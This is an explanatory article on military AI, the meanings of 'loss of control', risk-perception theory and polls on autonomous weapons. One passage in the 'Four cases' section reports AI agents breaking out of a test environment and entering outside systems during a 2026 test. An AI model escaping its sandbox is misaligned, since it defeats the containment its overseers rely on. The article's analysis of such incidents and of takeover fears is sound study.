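# Military AI and public fear of losing control of AI

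## Military AI, loss of control and risk perception

Military AI is any artificial intelligence system that armed forces develop or use. The term covers software that schedules repairs or searches satellite images, programs that advise commanders, and the guidance systems of some weapons. Armed forces have adopted these systems while many people have come to fear that humans will lose control of AI. The extreme form of that fear is an AI takeover, in which AI systems rather than people decide what happens. It is not obvious whether people connect this fear with military AI. The connection seems natural, since a machine that kills without human approval looks like a step towards machines that nobody can stop. But people may fear a takeover because of what companies and researchers say AI can do, or what they have seen it do, and give little thought to armies.

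Much of the confusion comes from the two meanings of "loss of control". Loss of control over a weapon means that a particular weapon does something its operators did not intend or cannot stop, because of an error, hacking or the weapon's speed. Loss of control over AI means that people can no longer reliably correct or stop AI systems in general. A missile battery that fires on a friendly aircraft is outside its crew's control for a few seconds, but this does not mean that people have lost control of AI.

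Diplomats and lawyers mostly use "loss of control" to refer to weapons, though a reader could sometimes mistake their language for a warning of AI takeover. *First Committee of the General Assembly*, a guide from the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA), lists "loss of control of the system" with proliferation and terrorist acquisition as risks that could catastrophically threaten international peace. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) speaks of a potential "loss of human control over the use of force". That wording covers even a weapon that works perfectly, because inputs from the environment trigger the strike and the user cannot determine the exact target in advance (ICRC 2026). A poll that finds people worried about either problem measures worry about weapons and gives little evidence of whether they expect a takeover.

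### Weapons and loops

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) points out that most official definitions are based on those two acts. Because they classify a weapon by a person's role in the attack, a simple device can qualify as easily as a sophisticated one.

The human role in military AI systems is usually described in terms of a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, it acts with no further human intervention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches these terms to the Pentagon's categories. "In the loop" corresponds to semi-autonomous weapons,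 which engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile that guides itself to a ship an operator has chosen therefore still has a human in the loop.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes writers for using phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" interchangeably, although some of these phrases describe what a machine can do and others describe policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, a number of news reports have wrongly stated that US policy forbids lethal autonomous weapons. Reports also often claim that the policy requires manual human control of a weapon, when it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard that officials describe as flexible.

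Autonomous weapons can still be under human control. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the ICRC observes that a human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons now in use and can intervene in real time. Most fire at objects such as incoming missiles, radars or warships, in places without civilians. However, the ICRC expects current trends to erode these limits, particularly the rapid adoption of AI in targeting and the spread of offensive systems such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

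States came closer to a common definition of autonomous weapons in 2026. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed the subject since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. Its members adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. In another session, which the UN transcribed automatically, the chair explained that the agreed wording is a working characterization based on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The experts have two more years to draft a text whose legal form remains open.

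In the argument about fear, deployment means the actual use of a system by armed forces, as distinct from a plan, a test or a story about one. A capability claim is a statement by a company, researcher or commentator about what AI can do or soon will do. The two often reach the public in the same news story. For example, in a dispute about deployment, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, refused the Pentagon unrestricted access to the company's models. He made the modest capability claim that today's most advanced systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

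### Four cases

The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, if "unsophisticated" ones, because a sensor sets off the explosion when it detects weight or heat that fits a general target profile, and no person chooses the victim. The US directive on autonomy in weapons excludes mines. Mines need no AI, so a mine that kills a farmer is a grave failure of control over a weapon but has no bearing on control over AI. People who tell a pollster that they oppose "weapons that choose their own targets" are probably picturing robots, but taken literally, their answer also covers landmines.

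A program that recommends targets to a commander is military AI, and it may shape who dies, but it is not an autonomous weapon so long as a person decides on each attack. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the mild example of a vision system that draws an operator's attention to notable objects but cannot respond to them. The ICRC also treats such tools separately from autonomous weapons. However, having a "human in the loop" means only that a person approves each attack, not that the person has the time or information to refuse. If recommendations arrive faster than anyone can check them, that approval adds little control.

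A drone that loses its radio link and attacks alone is the hardest of the four cases to classify. If it finishes a strike on a target that its operator had already selected, it has behaved like a guided missile. If it picks a new target when its makers meant it to wait for orders, its operators have lost control of a weapon. The Department of Defense's directive, as worded before its 2023 update, required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed not to choose new targets when communications fail. But jamming is a main reason for giving weapons autonomy, and if the makers wanted the drone to go on alone, it is an autonomous weapon that worked. The GGE's *Rolling Text* (2025), in its December 2025 draft, still counts a weapon as autonomous if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. The chair later distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers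 themselves have picked out and a class of objects within which the system finds its own targets. An order to destroy "any tank in this valley" is of the second kind, because the machine chooses the tank.

The last case involves no weapon. A general-purpose AI agent, a program that carries out long computer tasks by itself, breaks out of its test environment and enters outside systems, as agents did during a test at OpenAI in summer 2026. This is an AI incident, meaning an observed case of an AI system acting against its instructions or outside its permitted bounds. It may hurt nobody, and it is very far from a takeover. But of the four cases, it bears most directly on loss of control over AI, because companies are making this general kind of system more capable and deploying it widely.

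The most lethal of these cases is therefore not the most informative about AI takeover. The technologies and the reasons for worry also differ. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the US military is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model in autonomous weapons. Amodei objected that the models are too unreliable for weapons, whereas a takeover would require extremely capable systems. A person can consistently hold both fears, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

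### How people judge a new danger

Risk perception is people's judgment of how likely and how bad a danger is. Engineers usually calculate risk by multiplying the probability of an event by the size of the harm, but most people consider more than that. "Perception of Risk" (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, draws on studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on many qualities. The ratings fell largely along two dimensions. One is dread, which is high when people feel that they cannot control a hazard, that it could kill many at once, and that they did not choose to be exposed to it. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science, or slow to show its harm. Dread better predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted it regulated.

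Autonomous weapons plausibly rate high on both dread and unfamiliarity, and an AI takeover higher still, whereas landmines are dreaded but familiar. This similarity between autonomous weapons and an AI takeover does not show that fear of the weapons produces fear of the takeover. People dread both nuclear war and pandemics, for example, and each fear can be explained without the other.

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) offer a theory of how fear might spread. It is meant to explain why events that experts rate as minor sometimes cause enormous public reactions. In their account, a risk event sends out signals, which pass through "stations" such as scientists, news media, activist groups, public agencies and circles of friends. Each station filters the signals, strengthens or weakens them, and passes them on. A large volume of coverage, open disputes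 among experts, dramatic presentation and charged symbols (their example is the mushroom cloud for nuclear energy) can all raise concern. People then interpret what reaches them and react, and their reactions have further effects, which spread outwards like ripples in a pond.

The most relevant part of the theory here is signal value, meaning what an event seems to portend. A train crash may kill many people and disturb few beyond their families, because people understand trains. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country if people read it as a sign that nobody understands or controls the technology. In an example from Kasperson and colleagues, the public hears that waste has leaked beyond a disposal site and may conclude that the managers are not in control. People could draw much the same conclusion from news of an AI agent outside its test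 environment, or from an autonomous drone strike, provided they take the strike as a sign about AI and not about war.

Public concern about one risk can spread to related products and even to other technologies. Kasperson and colleagues describe how authorities recalled a Swiss cheese, Vacherin Mont d'Or, because of bacterial contamination. Rival French makers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by over 25%. Kasperson and colleagues also discuss the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which was unlikely to kill anyone but led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power. They suggest, without measurements, that it "may even have increased" concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. A spread of fear from military AI to AI in general would fall between these two cases, because the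 systems share the label "AI" but often differ in design and use.

The theory's second limit is that it also allows for the opposite result. Kasperson and colleagues describe attenuation, in which people underestimate serious hazards such as smoking, indoor radon or driving without a seat belt. People might also underestimate the risks of military AI if it comes to seem routine. Because the framework can accommodate both more fear and less, it predicts neither, and its creators called it "fledgling" and left its predictive power to later tests. Some of those tests have supported it. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed information on a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk they described grew as the message was passed on. Researchers for Britain's Health and Safety Executive concluded that the framework raises useful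 questions but does not fully explain the effects of the media, whose audiences weigh what they hear against their own experience (HSE, 2001). Neither finding settles whether alarm about one technology spreads to another, so signal value is best treated here as a hypothesis.

### The causal claim and how to test it

"Military deployment raises fear of an AI takeover" sounds like one claim. It needs four things to be true.

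1. People notice the deployment.
2. They see it as AI deciding for itself.
3. They carry the worry over from the weapon to AI in general.
4. The rise in fear is not due to some other cause.

The public may not notice military AI, because much of it is dull and much of the rest is secret. Senior US officials, for example, have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed lethal autonomous weapons. People can also misunderstand the deployments they do see. They may take a remotely piloted drone for an autonomous one, or read about an automatic defence gun on a warship and think of it as ordinary machinery. The ICRC objects even to describing a weapon as making a "decision", since a human always decides to launch the attack. Public fear, however, depends on people's impressions, whether or not they are accurate. Autonomous killing is unpopular, but a person can hate it on moral grounds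 without ever thinking about an AI takeover.

Even a real effect could be small, because fewer people remain at each step. In a hypothetical case, 40% of the public notice a military AI deployment, half of them see it as AI deciding for itself, and a quarter of those who see it that way become more afraid of losing control of AI. The deployment would then make 5% of the public more afraid (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25).

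One-off polls are the most common evidence. They can show how many people have heard of a deployment, what people think the system does, and how many fear a takeover on a given date, but not that one answer caused another. Their results are also sensitive to how questions are worded, especially to the word "control".

Correlations show whether the same people hold both attitudes. If people who oppose autonomous weapons were no more afraid of AI in general than everyone else, it would be doubtful that worry about the weapons carries over. A positive correlation supports the idea less than it seems to, because fear of AI may cause dislike of the weapons, or a general distrust of technology may cause both.

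Survey experiments deal with that problem by giving randomly chosen groups different wording or information, so that a difference in their answers must come from what they read. One group might read about an autonomous drone strike and another about an unrelated subject, before both answer questions about losing control of AI. This is the best available test of whether worry carries over, but it can overstate the effect on the public, because everyone assigned the story has to read it, while most people may never see the news. With the invented numbers above, the measured effect would be 12.5% of participants, two and a half times the effect in the public. Researchers also usually measure the effect within minutes, and it may fade.

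Readers of a story about a drone that hunts down soldiers learn both that an army used AI and that AI can now find and pursue a person unaided. Either fact could explain a rise in fear. To separate their effects, an experiment needs another group that reads about the same ability in civilian use, such as a drone that finds lost hikers. Without that comparison, researchers could mistake an effect of the capability for an effect of its military use.

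Before-and-after polls measure the whole chain under real conditions, including people who never hear the news. But other events can also affect the results. A company may release a new model or report an incident in the same month, and only a comparison group, such as people who had not heard of the deployment, can help separate the causes. Small effects are also hard to detect. Two separate polls of 1,000 people can easily differ by four percentage points by chance, so the five-point effect in the example would barely stand out. A flat trend therefore rules out a large effect on the public, but not a small one.

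All of this evidence concerns what people fear and why. Kasperson and colleagues reject any sharp distinction between "true" risk and risk as society sees it, but the distinction is needed here because a deployment could frighten millions of people without making an AI takeover more likely, or could raise the risk of a takeover with hardly anyone noticing.

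## When and why people object to autonomous weapons

In most polls, more people oppose autonomous weapons than support them, but the margin depends heavily on the question. Gallup surveyed 3,128 US adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* describes the main question as being about the United States "developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for use in military conflicts with other countries". Of those surveyed, 48% opposed this and 39% supported it. When Gallup asked about a case in which other nations develop such weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. Strong support roughly doubled, from 12% to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*.

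Support grew by 14 percentage points for a reason unrelated to how the weapons behave. China having autonomous weapons does not make American ones easier to control. Someone who feared a general loss of control over AI should, if anything, like the second case less, since more armies would have such weapons. The people who switched were probably either not very worried about control or more worried about a rival. The second explanation fits Gallup's finding that 87% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades.

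### Polls since 2013

The longest international series of polls comes from Ipsos, which worked for Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. Ipsos told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention, then asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. In January 2017, 56% were opposed. Opposition was 61% across 26 countries in late 2018, according to a January 2019 Ipsos release. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reported 61% again two years later, with 21% in support, among 20,505 adults in 28 countries. Opposition was highest in Sweden, at 76%, while 56% of respondents in India supported the weapons. The question probably nudges people towards opposition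 because it mentions moral implications.

Polls even differ on whether younger or older Americans are more supportive of autonomous weapons. In the 2017 poll, reported in Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, 41% of Americans under 35 supported the weapons, compared with 28% of those aged 50 to 64. In Gallup's 2025 survey, older Americans were more supportive. The eight years between the polls could explain the reversal, but so could the wording, since Ipsos asked about using the weapons in war and Gallup asked about the United States developing them.

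The political scientist Charli Carpenter found in 2013 that about 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. In 2015, Michael Horowitz, also a political scientist, ran an experiment to test whether context changed people's answers. Opposition weakened substantially when a scenario gave autonomous weapons more military utility than the alternatives, as Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) note in *Algorithmic Aversion?*.

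The dispute has a legal side because the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war, prohibits methods of warfare that offend the "dictates of public conscience", and campaigners cite polls as evidence of what that conscience is. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*, Carpenter (2016) wrote that Horowitz's data were "purporting to prove" that the public was less hostile than it had first appeared. Horowitz (2016) replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, calling Carpenter's survey "path-breaking" and defending his own. Both results can be right, because a bare question measures people's first reaction, while a framed one measures how they might react once a government has made its case. The framed questions are more useful for finding out what the objection depends on.

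Surveys tend to find more support for a ban on autonomous weapons than opposition to the weapons themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019) reports that in October 2019, 73% of respondents in ten European countries wanted their country to work towards a ban, and 13% did not. In the United States, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives people a briefing, with arguments on both sides, before they answer. The questionnaire for its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that 74% of 1,202 adults wanted the country to work for a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons. The figure was 81% in March 2024, according to the program's summary, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

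Two US polls from early 2026, taken during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, also show more opposition than Gallup did. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 21% favoured developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49% preferred research without deployment. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 57% disagreed that AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, and 29% agreed. Gallup surveyed Americans about AI again in June 2026, but its summary, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), contains no new figures on weapons.

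| Poll | Subject of the question | For the weapons | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, US respondents, 2018 | Use in war | 24% | 52% |
| Ipsos, 28 countries, 2020–21 | Use in war | 21% | 61% |
| Vigers and Lall, US, 2025 | US development | 39% | 48% |
| Vigers and Lall, US, 2025 | US development if other nations go first | 53% | 32% |
| Program for Public Consultation, US, 2025 | A treaty to ban them | 26% | 74% |
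| ARI, US, 2026 | Whether they may ever decide alone to kill | 29% | 57% |

The questions differ from row to row, so the table does not show a trend. Opposition is strongest when pollsters mention the lack of human involvement or offer a ban as an option, and weakest when they mention a rival. Campaigners and defence contractors could therefore each cite an accurate figure that supports their position.

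### The reasons people give

In the 2020–21 poll, Ipsos asked opponents which of several concerns they shared and let them choose more than one. Of these opponents, 66% said the weapons cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable, 42% worried about technical failures and 24% thought the weapons would be illegal. Opponents made up 61% of respondents, so about 40% of all adults polled objected on moral grounds and about 26% because of technical failures.

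The fear of malfunction is a fear of losing control over a weapon. Its importance varies a good deal between countries. In the 2018 poll, 65% of Australian opponents chose technical failures as a reason for their opposition, compared with 17% of Turkish opponents. The fear has some basis in past incidents. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite several in which the Patriot missile defence system mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. But people who hold this fear could drop it if the weapons became more reliable.

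Pollsters rarely ask about hacking separately. The Program for Public Consultation included it in a longer argument for a ban, along with malfunction and the difficulty of predicting how a weapon will perform on the battlefield. About 74% found the whole argument convincing, but the result doesn't show how many of them had hacking in mind. Hacking also involves losing control of a weapon, but to a human enemy rather than to a machine pursuing its own goals, and it can happen to remotely piloted drones too. Fear of hacking therefore differs from fear of AI takeover.

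Another objection is that nobody would be to blame if an autonomous weapon killed someone wrongfully. Philosophers call this a "responsibility gap". It seems unfair to punish a commander for a choice that the commander could neither foresee nor control, and pointless to punish the machine. Other scholars reply that armies already spread responsibility up the chain of command, and that programmers and commanders would still answer for carelessness. The objection assumes some loss of control, since a commander who had chosen the target would be easy to blame. But it is an objection to impunity, and people could raise it even about a weapon that almost never goes wrong.

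Moral objections are the most common in the Ipsos polls and the furthest from either kind of loss of control, since they can apply even to a weapon that hits exactly what its commander wanted. One version holds that killing by algorithm is an indignity because the machine treats its victim as a data point and does not understand what taking a life means, and because the victim cannot appeal to the attacker's humanity. Critics answer that "dignity" is a vague term, that human soldiers often behave worse than the argument assumes, and that victims may not care who or what kills them.

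Some moral objections may be doubts about competence. In July 2026, 73% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they did not trust AI to make ethical decisions, and 11% said that they did. People might distrust AI because they think it judges badly or because they think machines should not make ethical decisions at all. Better AI could change the minds of only the first group.

The fear that machines will turn on people is the only one of these reasons that clearly concerns loss of control over AI. Ipsos did not offer it as an option in 2018. Respondents could choose illegality, unaccountability, crossing a moral line, technical failures, expense, "something else" or "I don't know". Only 9% of opponents chose "something else", which suggests that few people felt the list had missed their worry. However, someone who feared that machines would turn on people might have chosen technical failures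 or the moral line instead.

The closest test is an argument from the Program for Public Consultation that weapons able to operate fully on their own are too risky. It asked respondents to imagine a swarm of thousands of drones starting to fire on a major city, and 81% found it convincing. A reader could take the swarm for a software fault, an enemy attack or a revolt. Earlier in the questionnaire, respondents had also read that some experts fear AI programs "could become uncontrollable by humans", while others find this exaggerated, which may have influenced what they pictured. The opposing case, which included the claim that AI weapons would be more accurate than soldiers, convinced 60%. At least 41% must therefore have found both arguments convincing, so finding an argument convincing did not necessarily settle a respondent's view.

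### What happens when the machine makes fewer mistakes

People tick the reasons a pollster lists for them, so their answers are weak evidence of which reasons actually move them. An experiment can show this. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka ran one in June 2022 with a sample of 999 US adults from the online platform Prolific, balanced by gender and party.

All the participants read the same story, in which their country had joined a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. Intelligence pointed to a training camp in a village. The commander had to choose between a remote-controlled drone, whose human pilot would decide which target to hit, and an autonomous drone, whose computer program would decide, once activated, "without further human input". Either drone would keep UN troops out of danger but might mistake civilians for insurgents.

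The researchers then randomly divided people into five groups of about 200 and varied what they read next. The control group received no further information. The other four groups read about each drone's risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, based on data from earlier operations. Two of these groups read that the risk was the same for both drones. One of the two also read that officers in the chain of command had a duty to minimize the risk and would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. Of the last two groups, one read that the remote-controlled drone was modestly riskier, and the other read that it was much riskier.

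Finally, everyone said which drone the commander should use. Participants could answer "neither", but the researchers then made them pick one.

In the control group, 7% chose the autonomous drone. The researchers report the other results mainly as odds ratios, which compare the odds in two groups. The odds are the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who did not. The other percentages in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the 7% and these ratios.

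| What the group read | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the size of the risk | (baseline) | 7% |
| Equal risk | 2.0 times the baseline | about 13% |
| Equal risk, and officers are accountable | 1.2 times the equal-risk group (may be chance) | about 16% |
| Remote-controlled drone modestly riskier | 10.2 times the equal-risk group | about 61% |
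| Remote-controlled drone much riskier | 1.2 times the modestly riskier group (may be chance) | about 66% |

Support for the autonomous drone rises by nearly 50 percentage points when its risk of killing civilians goes from equal to the other drone's to modestly lower. A bigger advantage adds little or nothing. Participants seem to have considered which drone was less likely to kill civilians, without giving much weight to how large the difference was.

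The smaller rise from 7% to 13% would make sense if people assume, unless told otherwise, that the machine makes more mistakes. This result disappears when the researchers leave out participants who could not recall the stated risk, or when they weight the sample to resemble the population. But a separate survey of 300 Americans supports the same explanation. They read the control group's story and estimated the risk of misidentification at around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. The more a person's estimates favoured the autonomous drone, the more likely they were to choose it.

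When people explained their choices in their own words, most of those in the control group who preferred the piloted drone mentioned mistakes, and many doubted that AI was advanced enough to tell civilians from fighters. One wrote that a piloted drone was less likely "to perform unexpected actions", which is almost literally a fear of losing control over a weapon. None of the quoted replies mentions machines turning on people. The researchers see these answers as part of a wider pattern called algorithm aversion, in which people prefer a human's judgement even where an algorithm does better. Patients, for example, prefer a doctor's diagnosis because they think an algorithm will overlook what is unique about them. If algorithm aversion partly explains opposition to autonomous weapons, that opposition has more in common with distrust of medical software than with fear of a machine revolt.

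Accountability made no detectable difference. Only 8 of the 216 people in the control group raised it on their own, although more than half of the opponents in the Ipsos polls had chosen it from a list. In another survey by the same researchers, of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone than for those caused by a piloted one, and 55% thought the same about moral responsibility. But people who thought so were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone. One possible explanation is that most people recognize the problem when it is pointed out but choose on other grounds. Another is that one sentence about accountable officers was too weak to reassure anybody.

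The researchers measured concern about dignity instead of varying it, because they took it to be a concern that comes with the technology. No group read anything about it. A month later, they surveyed the same participants again, and 836 responded. They asked whether "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and whether "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". They also described a prison system that planned to carry out executions with an autonomous machine, and asked whether this would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. Each person's score was the average of the three answers, on a scale from 1 to 6. People with higher scores were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, though this result, too, disappears when the researchers weight the sample.

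Among people who had read that the piloted drone was riskier to civilians, the link between dignity and choice was no longer statistically significant. "Dignity" may also be the wrong word for what bothers people. In the survey of 1,037 Americans, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a computer program and being killed by a pilot, but 41% thought the computer program was less ethical. Nobody used the word "dignity" in their own explanations. They wrote that killing should be done "by human hands", or that computers have no compassion.

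The experiment's participants were American and its targets were terrorists, against whom people may accept almost any weapon, so its results might not apply more widely. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues addressed both limitations in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, which reports a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the risk of error and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People in all four countries responded to information about risk in similar ways, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Support was higher overall in China than in the other three countries.

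### Trust and blame as machines gain autonomy

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka compared two drones at opposite ends of the scale of autonomy. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments on a representative sample of the US public, varying how much autonomy the machine had and how much remained with people. They measured support for using military force, trust in the system, and how much people blamed the drone's operator when a mistake killed civilians. They distinguished trust in reliability, the belief that the system will work, from interpersonal trust, the kind that people place in one another.

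Trust in reliability hardly changed between full human control and full machine autonomy. Interpersonal trust fell as the machine's autonomy increased, and so did blame for the operator.

The first result seems to conflict with the survey in which Americans guessed that an autonomous drone would misidentify its targets more often. The studies' designs may explain the difference. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka showed people both drones together, which invites a comparison. If participants in the later experiments judged a single system by itself, they had no human pilot to make the machine look worse by comparison. News reports about autonomous weapons also usually describe one system, so a real deployment could provoke less aversion than the drone experiment, where only 7% initially chose the machine.

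The fall in interpersonal trust means that people can expect a machine to work and still feel that something is lost when it replaces the human. This is closer to the moral objection than to a fear of error. It could also include some unease about control, but the measure does not show whether people miss the pilot's conscience or the pilot's ability to call off the strike.

The result on blame gives some empirical support to the worry about a responsibility gap, in which nobody answers for a killing. People blame the operator less as the machine takes over. They may blame commanders or manufacturers instead, in which case someone would still be held responsible. The finding also suggests that an army that wanted to protect its personnel from public anger would have a reason to automate.

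### Fear of error, fear of takeover and moral objection

In the drone experiment, a large majority opposed the autonomous drone, but a majority favored it when told that it was slightly less likely to err than a human-controlled weapon. This implies that part of the opposition was a fear of error rather than of takeover. Technical progress should ease the fear of error by making machines more accurate, but it should increase the fear that machines will escape human control, because that danger grows as machines become more capable.

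Opposition to autonomous weapons is weak evidence that Americans fear an AI takeover, since so much of it fades when people are told that a weapon identifies targets accurately. But the result does not show that Americans lack this fear. Nobody asked the participants about takeover, and an accurate drone is still a narrow machine on a single mission. A person could choose it to spare civilians and still be terrified of a future superintelligence.

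Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka go further and predict that the public will support autonomous weapons if they prove better than human-operated ones at telling targets from civilians. This prediction is too confident. Participants had to take the risk figures as given, but in a real war the figures would come from an army or a manufacturer, and many people would not believe them. The Program for Public Consultation's respondents were receptive to this doubt when they read that no amount of testing can show how such weapons will perform in battle. Participants also had to choose one of the two drones, so some may have picked the less deadly one without wanting armies to have it.

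Others reply that some opposition is moral and does not depend on outcomes. Researchers call such objections non-contingent, meaning that no improvement in the technology could answer them. The same experiment provides evidence for this. When both drones carried an equal risk, close to nine in ten participants still preferred the one with a human pilot. In the survey of 300 Americans, people who thought the risks were about equal also leaned towards the piloted drone. Even when the piloted drone was much more dangerous to civilians, about a third chose it.

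That third is probably the best available estimate, though a rough one, of how many Americans would oppose autonomous weapons however well they performed. It includes people who disbelieved or skimmed past the figures, as well as people who wanted someone able to call off the strike. Conversely, some people with a firm moral objection may have chosen the autonomous drone because they thought killing more civilians was even worse. In the data, their answers look the same as those of people with no moral objection.

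The moral objection is therefore real, though many people who share it will set it aside when lives are at stake. Like the fear of error, it is different from a fear of takeover. Someone who believes that only humans may kill humans would object even to a weapon that obeyed every order and could be switched off at any moment. If autonomous weapons become more accurate, and people believe they have, this objection will probably make up a growing share of the remaining opposition.

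## Whether fear of AI in general goes with opposition to military AI

If worry about military AI makes people more worried about AI in general, or the reverse, people who fear AI should also tend to oppose its military uses. Researchers can check this by asking the same people about both, though a correlation alone would not show that one attitude caused the other.

### Support for six military uses

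Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, put both sets of questions to 9,000 people. Ipsos ran the survey online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with 1,000 respondents each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the UK, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to their predictions and analysis before they had any data. One prediction was that people who saw more risk in AI would be less supportive of military AI.

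Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The first three uses in the table do not directly involve lethal force, and the last three do. Within each group, the researchers meant each use to leave more of the decision to the machine than the one before. The table gives average ratings in the countries with the lowest and highest overall support, and in the United States.

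| Use of AI | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 |

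In all nine countries, respondents rated the autonomous lethal system lowest and preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones. Otherwise, they rated the uses fairly similarly. Americans, for example, rated identifying targets for air strikes only 0.37 points below reading satellite images. People who approved of the non-lethal uses also tended to approve of the lethal ones. The correlation between the two averages was 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

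The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, but Jungherr and colleagues give it as 3.5 when they write that average support in every country was above the midpoint. The error affects only the UK's average of 3.89 for the autonomous lethal system, which they correctly describe a page later as below the midpoint. British respondents leaned slightly against that system, while averages elsewhere ranged from 4.15 in Germany to 5.06 in Taiwan.

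This is much more approval than Ipsos found in 2020–21, when 61% of people across 28 countries opposed autonomous weapons. The wording probably explains much of the difference. The new question described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield", which leaves out civilians and makes the weapon sound protective. In the new survey, Americans' agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control averaged 6.05 out of 7, yet they gave 4.31 to a system that would make such decisions on its own. Many people seem to hold the principle sincerely but allow exceptions. Similarly, most participants in the drone experiment set aside their preference for a human pilot once the machine was less likely to kill civilians.

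The share of respondents who said they could not assess any of the six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. These people tended to see fewer benefits in AI and to object more strongly to lethal autonomy, so leaving them out could have distorted the results. The researchers estimated the missing ratings from each person's other answers, and they got almost the same results when they dropped everyone who had rated none of the uses. The French figure also matters for the causal claim, because people who have no opinion about military AI are unlikely to have concluded from it that humans will lose control of AI.

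### Perceived risk and support

Jungherr and colleagues measured fear of AI in general by asking people how far they agreed, again from 1 to 7, with four statements: that AI is likely to cause widespread unemployment, that "we risk losing control over our lives" as AI takes over decision-making, that AI will help parties manipulate voters, and that unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity. Each person's score was the average of their four answers. The second and fourth statements concern loss of control over AI, although someone could agree with the second while thinking of a bank's lending software.

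Agreement was high, and in seven of the nine countries the statement about existential threats had the highest average of the four, including 5.59 in the United States and 5.60 in the UK. The statement is easy to accept because it is only about what "unchecked" development "could" do. The German version had stronger wording, that uncontrolled AI development *will* be an existential threat, which may partly explain why Germans agreed less, at 5.03.

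The researchers then used a regression, which estimates how support differs between people who differ in one attitude but are alike in the others. Besides perceived risk, the model included perceived benefits of AI, moral opposition to lethal autonomy, hawkishness (readiness to accept military force), confidence in the international order, trust in major powers, age, education and gender.

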